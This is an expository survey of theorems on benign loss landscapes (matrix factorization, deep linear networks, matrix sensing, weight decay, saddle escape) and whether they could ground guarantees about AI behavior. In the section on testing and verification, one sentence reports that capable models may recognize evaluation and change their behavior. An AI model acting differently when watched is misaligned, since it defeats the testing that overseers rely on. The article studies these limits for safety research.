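# Training objectives with provably benign landscapes as a route to verifiable AI behavior

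## What a benign loss landscape is and why it might support a guarantee

Training a machine-learning model means searching for parameter values that make a loss small. The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, from a handful in a textbook regression to billions in a large language model. The loss, or objective, is a function of those numbers that measures how badly the model does on some data. The loss over all possible parameter values forms a surface called the loss landscape, and training moves downhill on it. Roughly, a landscape is benign when the lowest points are the only places where the descent can settle permanently.

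Mathematicians have proved that certain losses have benign landscapes, mostly for models much simpler than the neural networks in commercial use. They wanted to explain why a crude downhill search succeeds on problems where it could easily get stuck. The same theorems might also be useful in AI safety. Suppose a theorem lists every point where training can converge, and the model behaves acceptably at all of them. Then anyone with good reason to think that training converged also knows something about how the finished model behaves, without inspecting its internals. Most of the difficulty is in applying such a theorem to a real system.

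### Gradients, curvature and resting points

Write L(θ) for the loss at parameter values θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where the step size η is a small positive number. Practical training uses noisy and rescaled versions of this step. A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point, and plain gradient descent that starts there stays there.

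Critical points differ in kind, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the main tool for sorting them. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, positive where the surface bends up and negative where it bends down. A local minimum is a point no worse than its neighbors, while a global minimum has the lowest loss of any point at all. A local minimum with a loss above the lowest possible is spurious, and it is the classic trap for a downhill search. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. When the Hessian at a critical point has at least one negative eigenvalue, the point is a strict saddle. (On this definition a peak with downward curvature counts as a strict saddle too, which does no harm, since descent leaves peaks as well.)

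*Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) uses the usual definition of a benign landscape, as one where every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle. The strict-saddle condition matters because many suitably tuned descent methods escape strict saddles, while flatter saddles can delay them.

Some papers use "benign" in a weaker sense. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) calls a landscape "partially benign" when only one half of the definition holds. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves a conditional result for tree tensor networks, which compose multilinear maps along the branches of a tree. In these networks, a local minimum is global if its parameters have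 the smallest norm among all settings that compute the same function. Even so, gradient descent takes more than polynomial time to learn some functions that these networks can represent.

### An example with two parameters

Take a model that multiplies its input x by one number u and then by another, v, so that it computes x → uvx. Its task is to return x unchanged. If x² averages 1 over the data, half the mean squared error is

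f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

If a single parameter p replaced the product, the loss would be ½(p − 1)², a convex bowl. Splitting p into two factors makes the loss non-convex, and deep networks do much the same when they pass a signal through successive layers of weights.

The two components of the gradient are (uv − 1)v and (uv − 1)u. Both are zero only when uv = 1 or u = v = 0, so the critical points are a hyperbola and the origin. The Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − 1 off it. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Moving away from the origin along the line u = v lowers the loss from ½, and moving along u = −v raises it, so the origin is a strict saddle. On the hyperbola the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The landscape is therefore benign, because every critical point is either a global minimum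 or a strict saddle.

The hyperbola holds infinitely many parameter settings, among them (1, 1), (−2, −½) and (100, 0.01). Their weights have little in common, and the loss's curvature across the hyperbola is about 10,000 at the last setting, against 2 at the first. Yet all of them compute x → x, so anyone who knows that training reached a minimum knows the model's output on every input without looking at u or v. Getting close to a minimum is also enough to bound the error. If the loss is at most ε, then uv lies within √(2ε) of 1, so a loss of 0.00005 limits the error to at most one percent of the input.

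One might object that the landscape did no work here. A loss close to zero proves that the model is close to x → x, whatever the surface looks like elsewhere. This is correct, and it holds whenever the lowest possible loss is known. The landscape result adds a prediction, made before any training, that descent has no spurious minimum to fall into. It also helps when the data are noisy and nobody knows the floor in advance. A final loss of 0.3 might then be the best attainable or a trap, and on a benign landscape a check of the gradient and the curvature at that one point can settle which. (In practice the theorem has to be quantitative, so that a small gradient without appreciable downward curvature implies that a minimum is near.)

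Adding a third factor to the example changes the loss to ½(uvw − 1)². Every second derivative is then zero at the origin, so the saddle there is no longer strict, although every local minimum is still global.

Weight decay, a commonly used penalty on large weights, changes the function that minimizes the loss. Kamber and Parhi prove that penalized products of this kind, with any number of factors, still have a single minimizing function for all but two values of the target. With two factors, the loss is (uv − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²), and at its minimum uv equals 1 − λ/2 when λ is below 2 and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.5, every global minimum computes x → 0.75x instead of the target x → x. The minimum is as well understood as it was without the penalty, but the model's output is 25% too small.

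### Two losses, one of them out of reach

So far the loss has been an average over all the data the model might see. Wang and colleagues write the two versions that matter as

F(θ) = E ℓ(θ, z) and Fₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss on a single example. F is the population loss, an average over the whole data distribution. Fₙ is the empirical loss, an average over the n examples in the training set. Training usually minimizes Fₙ, but F tends to be easier to analyze, so a common strategy is to prove that F is benign and then show that with enough data Fₙ inherits its shape. For smooth losses the second step works by bounding how far the gradients and Hessians of the two can drift apart.

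In the two-parameter example the step is easy. With exact labels, Fₙ is f multiplied by the sample average of x², so any sample with a nonzero input gives the same critical points as f. Noisy labels move the minima from the hyperbola uv = 1 to uv = c, where c is the ordinary least-squares slope through the sample. If c is not zero, the landscape stays benign, but its minima compute x → cx.

When a loss has kinks, the empirical loss can fail to inherit the benign landscape of the population loss. Wang and colleagues studied robust phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector (up to sign) from the squares of its projections onto random directions, with the average absolute error as the loss. The population loss is benign, but in any fixed dimension of four or more, the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum with a probability that stays above 0.136 however large the sample grows.

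Their one-parameter example shows how a finite sample can create a false minimum. The population loss is −t², which peaks at zero, and the sample adds a|t|, where a is the average of n random numbers with mean zero. Half the time a is positive, and a|t| then outweighs −t² very close to zero and creates a small pit there. More data makes the pit smaller but not less likely. Earlier researchers had shown that a slightly smoothed version of the phase retrieval loss is benign even on finite data, so choosing the loss gives some control over whether such pits appear.

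### What a guarantee would need

An argument from the landscape to a system's behavior has to establish five claims.

1. A theorem characterizes every minimum of the loss.
2. The characterization holds for the finite-data loss, the one that training minimizes.
3. Training ends near one of these minima.
4. Every such minimum has the wanted property.
5. The property holds in deployment, on whatever inputs the system then meets.

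The first claim holds for the two-parameter model by the calculation above. The third needs care, because gradient descent that starts exactly on the line u = −v and takes small steps converges to the saddle. The fourth holds because the loss measures exactly the wanted property (return x). The fifth holds because a single nonzero training example fixes the function x → uvx everywhere.

The same is not true of larger models. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual case, in which "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere." A minimum of the training loss then determines what the model does only on the training data, and its behavior on other inputs depends on the biases of the optimizer and the architecture.

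The alignment literature has had a version of the fourth claim for some time. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a post on whether prediction tasks are safe to optimize, takes its central definition from the researcher Evan Hubinger, who counts a loss as outer aligned at optimum if all the models that perform optimally on it are aligned with our goals. This definition leaves open whether training finds an optimal model.

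For a guarantee, every local minimum must be acceptable, but it need not be global. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) contains a result of this type for rate reduction, an objective that rewards a model for sorting its internal features into distinct groups. Rate reduction is maximized, so local maxima take the place of minima. Within a stated range of the regularization parameter, every critical point is a local maximum or a strict saddle. At every local maximum, global or not, the features lie in incoherent low-dimensional subspaces, which roughly means that the groups do not overlap. The theorem has the right form for a safety argument because it establishes a property of every point where training could settle, though that property is still far from safe conduct.

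*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls the common belief that trained models satisfy their objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argues that it is false under realistic conditions for three reasons: the model class may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and the optimizer stops short. The paper also holds that it is practically impossible to turn the developer's intent into a formal objective without loss. A benign landscape helps only with the optimizer. Still, the argument is less damaging to a guarantee with tolerances, because a model that is certain to deviate from its objective may deviate only slightly. The two-parameter model, for example, never satisfies its objective exactly, but its error has a known bound. The objection about intent is harder to answer, as the weight-decay example suggests.

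### Testing, verification and arguments from the objective

Developers learn how a model behaves mostly by running the finished system on many inputs and looking at the outputs. This gives direct evidence about those inputs and statistical evidence about similar ones. But a capable model may recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites documented cases of this.

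Formal verification replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a proof. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the outputs, and either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or produces a counterexample. A typical query is whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel's value may change slightly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), who ran the field's annual contest, still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

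The networks in the contest ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and the largest was an image classifier. The vision transformer benchmark used two models with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, which were scaled down because transformers are so hard to verify. Production language models have billions of parameters, and the questions people most want answered about them can't be expressed in terms of small changes to pixels.

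An argument from the objective would differ from both because a landscape theorem starts from the loss and covers every minimum that any training run could reach, so it would still hold if the model were retrained from a new random start. A verification proof covers every input in some region, but only for one set of weights, so retraining voids it. However, the landscape argument must also establish the first three claims, which verification can skip because it does not depend on where training ended up or why. Where verification is feasible, it gives the firmer result. Both methods require stating the wanted property in mathematical terms, which is manageable for "the label does not change" and much harder for "the system is honest."

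### How much of this is a proposal

Nearly all of it, where safety is concerned. The landscape theorems exist, but no published AI system appears to rest its safety on one.

The closest published argument is probably by Bengio and colleagues, who propose an AI that only predicts and has no goals of its own. They require a training objective that is positive for every predictor except the Bayesian posterior, where it is zero. The Bayesian posterior is the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given a prior and the training data. An earlier paper on the same program, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), also relied on objectives whose global optimum gives exactly the desired probability.

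This resembles the landscape argument, but it does not show that the loss is benign in the network's parameters. The objective is defined on the predictor, and a unique best predictor does not rule out spurious minima among the parameters of the network that implements it. Similarly, ½(p − 1)² is a simple bowl in p, but the same loss in u and v has a saddle. Bengio and colleagues assume rather than prove that training converges, in the sense that noticeable errors become rare on the queries the system receives in use. They also require, as a separate condition, that the ideal predictor be safe when it operates behind a filter that withholds risky answers.

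For predictors that fall short of the ideal, their main theorem instead bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar loss, and the factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small but concede that neither can be computed directly. The safety case therefore depends mainly on dangerous predictors being rare, and no theorem about the landscape supports it.

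A second group of researchers wants to use the loss landscape to understand and shape models. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that current alignment methods shape the training data, and affect the resulting model's structure only indirectly, through the geometry of the loss and the course of training. *SLT for AI safety* argues that singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies this geometry, could be used to interpret and even shape a model's internals. It predicts that progress in this area will matter a good deal but says that such progress would not guarantee safety on its own.

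UK AISI lists the missing step as an open problem. Some proposed training methods come with proofs about the equilibrium of a game, but the proofs apply only if training has converged far enough. The Institute therefore asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. This question concerns the third claim, and a positive answer would be useful even without a full map of the landscape. According to the same agenda, training runs with identical architectures can arrive at qualitatively different solutions, which is a reason to care about the process as well as the endpoint. The Institute would like to steer a run before it goes wrong instead of only evaluating the final model.

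The Institute's alignment team aims for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet its specification given enough data, training and capacity, because it thinks evidence from current models may be too weak and full formal verification may be too hard. Its sketch of a safety case for debate, a training game meant to reward honest answers, rests on four claims much like the last three above. UK AISI says it is far from having such safety cases, partly because learning theory shows when training converges to a near-optimum "only if everything is convex." Taken literally, that is too strong, since ½(uv − 1)² is not convex and gradient descent with small enough steps still finds its minimum from almost any starting point. Mathematicians have proved the same kind of result for a family of much larger problems in which u and v are matrices.

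## Matrix problems in which every local minimum is known

In the simplest of these problems, a single vector has to reproduce a whole matrix. Let M be a symmetric n × n matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ ≥ 0. The eigenvalues are the factors by which M stretches space along n perpendicular directions, and the unit vectors u₁, …, uₙ along those directions are its eigenvectors. The parameters are the n entries of a vector x, and the loss is

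f(x) = ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖².

Here xxᵀ is the n × n table of products of the entries of x, and the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Every row of xxᵀ is a multiple of xᵀ, so xxᵀ has rank one, and minimizing f means finding the best rank-one approximation to M. Principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, solves the same problem when it keeps a single component.

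### The proof for rank one

The survey *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) proves that f is benign with nothing beyond elementary calculations. The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x, and since xxᵀx = ‖x‖²x, it vanishes exactly when

Mx = ‖x‖²x.

So x is either zero or an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue ‖x‖². The critical points are therefore the origin and the scaled eigenvectors ±√λₖuₖ.

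The Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M, where I is the identity matrix. At ±√λₖuₖ the curvature is 2λₖ along uₖ and λₖ − λᵢ along every other uᵢ. For k = 1 these are all positive, so both points are minima. For any other k the curvature along u₁ is λₖ − λ₁, which is negative, so the point is a strict saddle. At the origin the Hessian is −M, so the curvature along u₁ is again negative.

Take M = diag(4, 1), the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

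| Critical point | Loss | Hessian | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±(2, 0) | 0.25 | diag(8, 3) | global minimum |
| ±(0, 1) | 4 | diag(−3, 2) | strict saddle |
| (0, 0) | 4.25 | diag(−4, −1) | local maximum |

At (0, 1) the model reproduces the 1 but not the 4, and any small move toward (1, 0) lowers the loss. The lowest possible loss is 0.25 rather than zero because no rank-one matrix equals M.

### Equal loss and the same function

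Both minima give xxᵀ = diag(4, 0), so the sign of x does not affect the output. This requires λ₁ to be strictly larger than λ₂. If M is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, every vector of length one is a global minimum with loss 0.25, and there is still no spurious minimum. But the minima (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), which have no nonzero entry in common.

A theorem that rules out spurious minima may therefore show only that all local minima have equal loss, or it may show the stronger result that they all compute the same function, up to symmetries (such as the sign of x) that leave the output unchanged. Only the stronger result determines the model's behavior. With the weaker one, proving the fourth claim, that every minimum has the wanted property, still requires checking a whole set of functions with equal loss. Papers in this area tend to emphasize the weaker result, and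 whether the stronger one also holds often depends on an assumption that looks like a technicality, such as the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ here.

### Linear networks

*The Global Optimization Geometry of Low-Rank Matrix Optimization* (2017) treats the rectangular version, in which a product UVᵀ of two matrices with r columns each has to approximate a target matrix. Every local minimum is global, and all other critical points are strict saddles, whether r is less than, equal to or greater than the target's rank.

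A product of two matrices is a small neural network that multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then by another, with no nonlinearity between them. Longer products W_L⋯W₂W₁ are called deep linear networks. They have few direct uses because they compute only a linear map, whatever their depth. Theorists study them because their loss is non-convex in the weights, as in ordinary networks.

The oldest theorem here concerns linear autoencoders, which learn to return their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum is global. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, restates their assumptions. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and those of Y the targets. The network has two weight matrices and a squared-error loss, its input and output have the same dimension, and its middle layer is narrower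 than both. XXᵀ and XYᵀ are invertible, and the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ

has distinct eigenvalues. Roughly, Σ measures how much of the targets a linear map can predict from the inputs, direction by direction.

For an autoencoder, Y = X, so Σ = XXᵀ. With p units in the middle layer, every minimum computes the projection onto the p leading eigenvectors of Σ. The weights are not uniquely determined, because multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. The distinct eigenvalues play the same role as the gap in the rank-one problem, and the theorem is of the stronger kind.

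Kawaguchi extended the result to any number of layers of any widths. The theorem assumes squared error, XXᵀ and XYᵀ of full rank, an output dimension no larger than the input dimension, and distinct eigenvalues of Σ. Under these conditions, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. With two weight matrices, all the saddles are strict. With three or more, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature, like the origin of ½(uvw − 1)², so the landscape meets only half of the definition of benign. The paper also covers networks with rectified linear units, which replace negative values by zero, but it assumes that each path through the network is switched on or off at random, independently of the inputs and the weights. On average such a network is linear again, so this version adds little about real nonlinear networks.

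*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) simplifies the proof and requires only that X and Y have full row rank, meaning that no coordinate of the inputs, or of the targets, is a linear combination of the others. Without the assumption of distinct eigenvalues, however, reaching a global minimum may not determine the network's behavior. If XXᵀ is the 2 × 2 identity and the autoencoder has one middle unit, its minima are the projections onto every line through the origin, all with the same loss.

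### Why depth alone adds no false minima

*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2017) allows any loss that is convex and differentiable in the network's output and assumes nothing about the data, but it requires every hidden layer to be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The proof for two layers is short enough to give here.

Treat the loss as a function f(A) of the end-to-end matrix A = W₂W₁, and suppose that the output is at least as wide as the input (the other case follows by transposing everything). At a local minimum the derivatives with respect to W₁ and W₂ vanish, which gives

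W₂ᵀ∇f(A) = 0 and ∇f(A)W₁ᵀ = 0.

If W₁ sends no nonzero input to zero, the second equation implies ∇f(A) = 0. Otherwise, there is a unit vector u perpendicular to everything W₁ can produce. For any vector w and any small enough nonzero δ, adding δwuᵀ to W₂ doesn't change the product W₂W₁ or the loss, so the new point is still a local minimum. The first equation must therefore hold there too. Subtracting its old version from the new one gives wᵀ∇f(A) = 0 for every w, so ∇f(A) = 0. Since f is convex, A minimizes it.

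The step that moves W₂ works only at a local minimum. At a saddle, nearby points with the same loss need not be critical points, so a network with all its weights at zero can have a zero gradient even though ∇f(0) is not zero.

The same argument also shows that if f is strictly convex in A, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, it has at most one minimizer, so all local minima compute the same function. For squared error, strict convexity requires the training inputs to span the input space. Suppose instead that there is a single training example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and that the network computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The loss is ½(a₁ − 1)², so every local minimum has loss zero and a₂ can be anything. On the input (0, 1) the output is a₂, so the theorem holds but does not constrain the network's behavior on that input.

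The theorem can also be vacuously true. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the usual logistic loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow.

Differentiability is essential. Laurent and von Brecht give the example, up to a constant, of f(a, b) = |a| + max(1 − b, 0), whose lowest value is zero. With two layers, a = wp and b = wq, where w is the first layer and (p, q) is the second. At w = 0, p = 1, q = 0 the loss is 1. Nearby it is |w|p + 1 − wq, which is at least 1 while |q| < p. A kink therefore creates a local minimum that is not global, as in the robust phase retrieval loss that Wang and colleagues studied. Separately, the tree tensor networks of Furman and colleagues extend the chain of matrices to a tree.

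### Recovering a matrix from measurements

In the problems so far, the training data determine every entry of the target matrix. In matrix sensing, the data are only n measurements of an unknown d₁ × d₂ matrix M* of rank r*, each a weighted sum of its entries with known weights. The model is again a product UVᵀ, where U and V each have r columns, and this search rank r may differ from r*. Training minimizes the squared mismatch between the measurements of UVᵀ and those of M*. Here the second of the five claims requires a proof that the landscape keeps the structure it has in the fully observed problem when n is much smaller than the number of entries.

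The classical condition for this is the restricted isometry property. Write 𝒜(E) for the list of n measurements of a matrix E. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, define the property at rank k with constant δ as

(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ ‖𝒜(E)‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖E‖² for every E of rank at most k.

The relevant E is the error UVᵀ − M*, whose rank is at most r + r*. If the property holds at that rank, the training loss is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the loss under full observation. When the weights are independent Gaussians, on the order of k(d₁ + d₂)/δ² measurements are enough with high probability, far fewer than d₁d₂ when k is small.

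McRae and Zhang found the exact threshold. If

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r))

at rank r + r*, then every second-order critical point, meaning a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature, lies close to the truth. The threshold is ½ when r = r*, and 2/3 when r is four times r*. Without noise or weight decay, every such point gives exactly M*. With either of them,

‖UVᵀ − M*‖ ≤ [6√r*·λ + √(r + r*)·max(s − λ, 0)] / (threshold − δ),

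where λ is the strength of the weight decay and s measures the noise. For a safety argument this is probably the most useful type of theorem in the whole area. It limits the error at every point where a method that escapes strict saddles could settle, whether or not that point is a global minimum.

The same paper shows that a larger search rank can make the landscape worse, contrary to a common belief. Its counterexample uses measurements that preserve all lengths in the space of matrices except along one direction G, which they shrink. The theorem requires the ratio between the largest and smallest values of ‖𝒜(E)‖², over errors E of unit size and rank r + 1, to stay below 1 + 2√r. With a true rank of 1 and the construction's two constants set to 4 and 6, the ratios for r = 1, 2 and 3 are about 2.1, 2.7 and 3.7, below the limits of 3, 3.8 and 4.5. At r = 4 the ratio is 6, above the limit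 of 5, and a spurious minimum appears. The ratio rises because errors of higher rank can align more closely with G, and an error of rank five can align with it completely. The matrix at the spurious minimum has rows and columns perpendicular to those of M*, so it recovers no part of M*.

McRae and Zhang saw the same effect with ordinary Gaussian measurements, so it is not limited to artificial cases. They used 475 measurements of 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2, which have 2,550 entries each, and averaged the results over 50 random draws. Training succeeded at search rank 2, ran into spurious minima at slightly larger ranks and succeeded again at still larger ones. They leave the reason open.

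### Where the isometry condition fails

*Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) calls the requirements on the number and geometric uniformity of the measurements "quite stringent". Dense Gaussian weights satisfy them but take a lot of computation to generate and a lot of memory to store. Weights of the form abᵀ, with one random vector for the rows and one for the columns, need less of both, but the property fails for them. Each weight matrix abᵀ has rank one, so the upper bound has to hold for it. Its own measurement responds to it so strongly that, even averaged over n measurements, the ratio in the definition is at least about d₁d₂/n. Keeping that ratio near 1 takes about as many measurements as the matrix has entries.

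*Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) avoids this problem by using weaker conditions. The lower bound, with constant α, need only hold for differences M − M*, where M has rank at most r. The upper bound, with constant β, need only hold on the tangent space of M*, roughly the directions in which M* can move without changing its rank. If β/α is below 6/(√5 + 2), about 1.42, every second-order critical point is again close to the truth. On the order of r(d₁ + d₂)log(d₁ + d₂) random measurements of the form abᵀ suffice, which is nearly the fewest possible when r is close to r*.

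Matrix completion is harder because each measurement reveals only one entry, as when a service predicts missing film ratings from the ones it has. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, and if nobody observed that entry, all its measurements are zero and the lower bound fails. The known theorems assume that M* is incoherent, which means that its weight is spread over many rows and columns, and they apply to a loss with an added penalty that pushes UVᵀ toward incoherence. McRae points to counterexamples showing that his own condition fails for completion without a guarantee of this kind. The observed entries cannot fully confirm that M* is incoherent, because it may have a large entry that nobody observed.

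Phase retrieval also belongs to this family, since each squared projection ⟨a, x*⟩² of the unknown vector x* is a measurement of the rank-one matrix x*x*ᵀ. Take x* of length one, Gaussian vectors a, and the smooth loss, which averages the squared differences between ⟨a, x⟩² and ⟨a, x*⟩². The population loss works out to

F(x) = 2‖xxᵀ − x*x*ᵀ‖² + (‖x‖² − 1)².

The first term is eight times the rank-one loss with M = x*x*ᵀ. The gradient of F is zero at ±x*, at the origin, and at every vector of length 1/√3 perpendicular to x*. The origin is a local maximum, and at the perpendicular vectors the curvature along x* is −8, so the only minima are ±x* and F is benign. These two minima differ only in sign, which no measurement can detect. Researchers have proved that the landscape of this smooth loss stays benign on a finite sample with enough measurements.

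### A constraint that removes the way out

*Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2025) describes a strategy common to the proofs for sensing, completion and phase retrieval. The strategy is to analyze a base case exactly, typically the fully observed rank-one problem, and then show that the landscape stays benign under small changes such as partial observation, higher rank or mild noise. Zhang tested whether this stability holds when all entries of the factors must be nonnegative. Applications in clustering and image analysis often need this constraint, and enforcing it only requires resetting negative entries to zero after each training step.

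With the constraint, the fully observed rank-one case is still benign. But for every δ > 0, some measurements that satisfy the isometry property produce a spurious minimum, whereas without the constraint there are none for any δ below ½. If the true rank is above one, spurious minima can occur even under full observation. Raising the search rank does not reliably remove them in either case.

A clustering problem with four points makes the failure visible. Points 1 to 3 belong together and point 4 is on its own, so M has a 1 wherever two points share a cluster and a 0 elsewhere. The model UUᵀ gives each point a row of two nonnegative numbers, and the loss is ½‖UUᵀ − M‖². A correct answer is (1, 0) for the first three points and (0, 1) for the fourth. Now consider (1/√2, 1/√2) for the first three and (0, 0) for the fourth. This fits the large cluster perfectly, ignores the lone point and has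 a loss of ½. Changing the fourth row to (a, b), with both numbers small, changes the loss by approximately

(3/2)(a + b)² − (a² + b²).

Without the constraint, b = −a makes this negative, so training escapes. If a and b cannot be negative, (a + b)² is at least a² + b², so every such change raises the loss. Zhang proves that no other small change lowers the loss.

Constraints and penalties are the obvious tools for giving a model a desired property, but each one changes the landscape, so a theorem about the original loss may no longer apply. This is true even when the correct answer satisfies the added constraint.

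### Weight decay from three layers on

The most widely used penalty has the same kind of effect. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified every critical point of

‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖².

Earlier work had shown that with two layers, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. Spurious minima can exist with three or more layers.

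A network with one weight per layer shows where these local minima come from. Let the loss be (m − w₁w₂w₃)² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃², where the network should learn x → mx for some positive m and the squared weights are a penalty. Near the origin, the first term can fall only through −2mw₁w₂w₃, which is cubic in the weights, while the penalty is quadratic. Close enough to the origin the penalty is larger, so the origin is a local minimum for every m. With two weights, the corresponding term is −2mw₁w₂, which is quadratic like the penalty. Once m exceeds 1, this term outweighs the penalty in some directions, and the origin becomes a strict saddle.

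At any critical point other than the origin, the three factors have equal size w, where w⁴ − mw + 1 = 0. This equation has two positive solutions when m is above 4/3^(3/4), about 1.755. The larger solution gives a local minimum, and the smaller gives a saddle between that minimum and the origin.

| m | Loss at the origin (x → 0) | Loss at the other minimum | Function there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | no other minimum | |
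| 1.9 | 3.61 | 3.79 | x → 0.84x |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | x → x |
| 3 | 9 | 5.71 | x → 2.24x |

For matrices, Chen and colleagues give the exact conditions in terms of the singular values of Y, which are stretching factors like eigenvalues but exist for any matrix. Let λ be the product of all the λₗ. At a critical point, layer l has singular values σ/√λₗ, and each σ is paired with a singular value y of Y through

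σ^(2L−1) − √λ·y·σ^(L−1) + λσ = 0.

For L ≥ 3, two distinct positive solutions exist when y is above

y_c = [2(L − 1)/(L − 2)]·[(L − 2)/L]^(L/(2L−2))·λ^(1/(2L−2)).

The critical point is a local minimum exactly when every nonzero σ is the larger of two such solutions and the nonzero σ are paired with the largest singular values of Y. It is a global minimum exactly when each σᵢ minimizes (z^L − √λ·yᵢ)² + λLz² over z ≥ 0. Every critical point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle, unless some singular value of Y equals y_c (counting only as many singular values as the narrowest layer has units), in which case a non-strict saddle exists.

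It follows that the all-zero network is a local minimum at every depth of three or more, and that there can be many false minima. If ten distinct singular values of Y lie above y_c and the layers are wide enough, the networks at the local minima compute eleven different matrices, each keeping the k largest components of Y for a different k from 0 to 10.

Kamber and Parhi extend their uniqueness result for the global minima from single numbers to matrices. They give every layer the same penalty, λ/L, and assume that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. With two layers the global minima always compute a single end-to-end matrix. With three or more they do so unless a singular value of Y equals

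τ = (1 − 1/L)·[L/(L − 2)]^((L−2)/(2L−2))·λ^(L/(2L−2)).

In the table L = 3 and λ = 3, so τ = 2, and at m = 2 the functions x → 0 and x → x tie. Targets that equal τ exactly form a set of measure zero, so random noise in the data would almost surely prevent a tie. But near the threshold, a tiny change in the data can still change the unique best function greatly, from x → 0 at m = 1.99 to one close to x → x at m = 2.01.

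This uniqueness concerns global minima only. With two layers there are also no spurious minima, so every local minimum computes the same matrix and the theorem is of the stronger kind. With three layers the best function is almost always unique, but training may stop at a different one. For m = 3, gradient descent with small steps reaches x → 2.24x when all three weights start at 0.4, but x → 0 when they start at 0.3.

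## Whether training reaches the minima a theorem describes

A benign landscape has no false minima, but descent can still end at a saddle. For the two-parameter loss ½(uv − 1)², this happens from starts on the line u = −v. A line has no area, so a start drawn at random from the plane lands on it with probability zero. A similar result holds for strict saddles in general, and this is the usual argument for the third claim, that training ends near a minimum. The argument does not establish how long training takes to escape a saddle or whether it converges at all.

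### Why descent almost never ends at a strict saddle

Gradient descent is nearly linear close to a critical point. With step size η, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by approximately 1 − ηλ. Near the origin of the two-parameter loss, a step with η = 0.1 multiplies displacement along u = −v by about 0.9 and displacement along u = v by about 1.1. Gradient descent can therefore converge to the origin only if it starts with no component in the growing direction.

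*Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves a general version by adapting a method that Jason Lee and others used in 2016. The proof relies mainly on the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. Near a strict saddle, the points that stay nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. A run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface at some step, so the starting points that lead to the saddle are those that reach the surface after some number of steps, possibly zero. For each number of steps, the set of such points has zero volume, and so does the union of these sets. The saddles need not be isolated, because countably many such surfaces are enough to cover all of them.

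The proof assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that a descent step never maps a set of positive volume to one of zero volume, and that no Hessian eigenvalue at a critical point equals 1/η, where η is the step size.

The factor 1 − ηλ also exceeds 1 in size when λ is above 2/η, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. The theorem therefore excludes very sharp minima along with saddles. With η = 0.001 the limit is 2,000, so descent from almost every start fails to converge to (100, 0.01), where the curvature is about 10,000, but it can converge to (1, 1), where the curvature is 2. Excluding the sharper minimum is harmless in the two-parameter model because both settings compute x → x. But when minima with equal loss compute different functions, the step size helps determine which function training produces.

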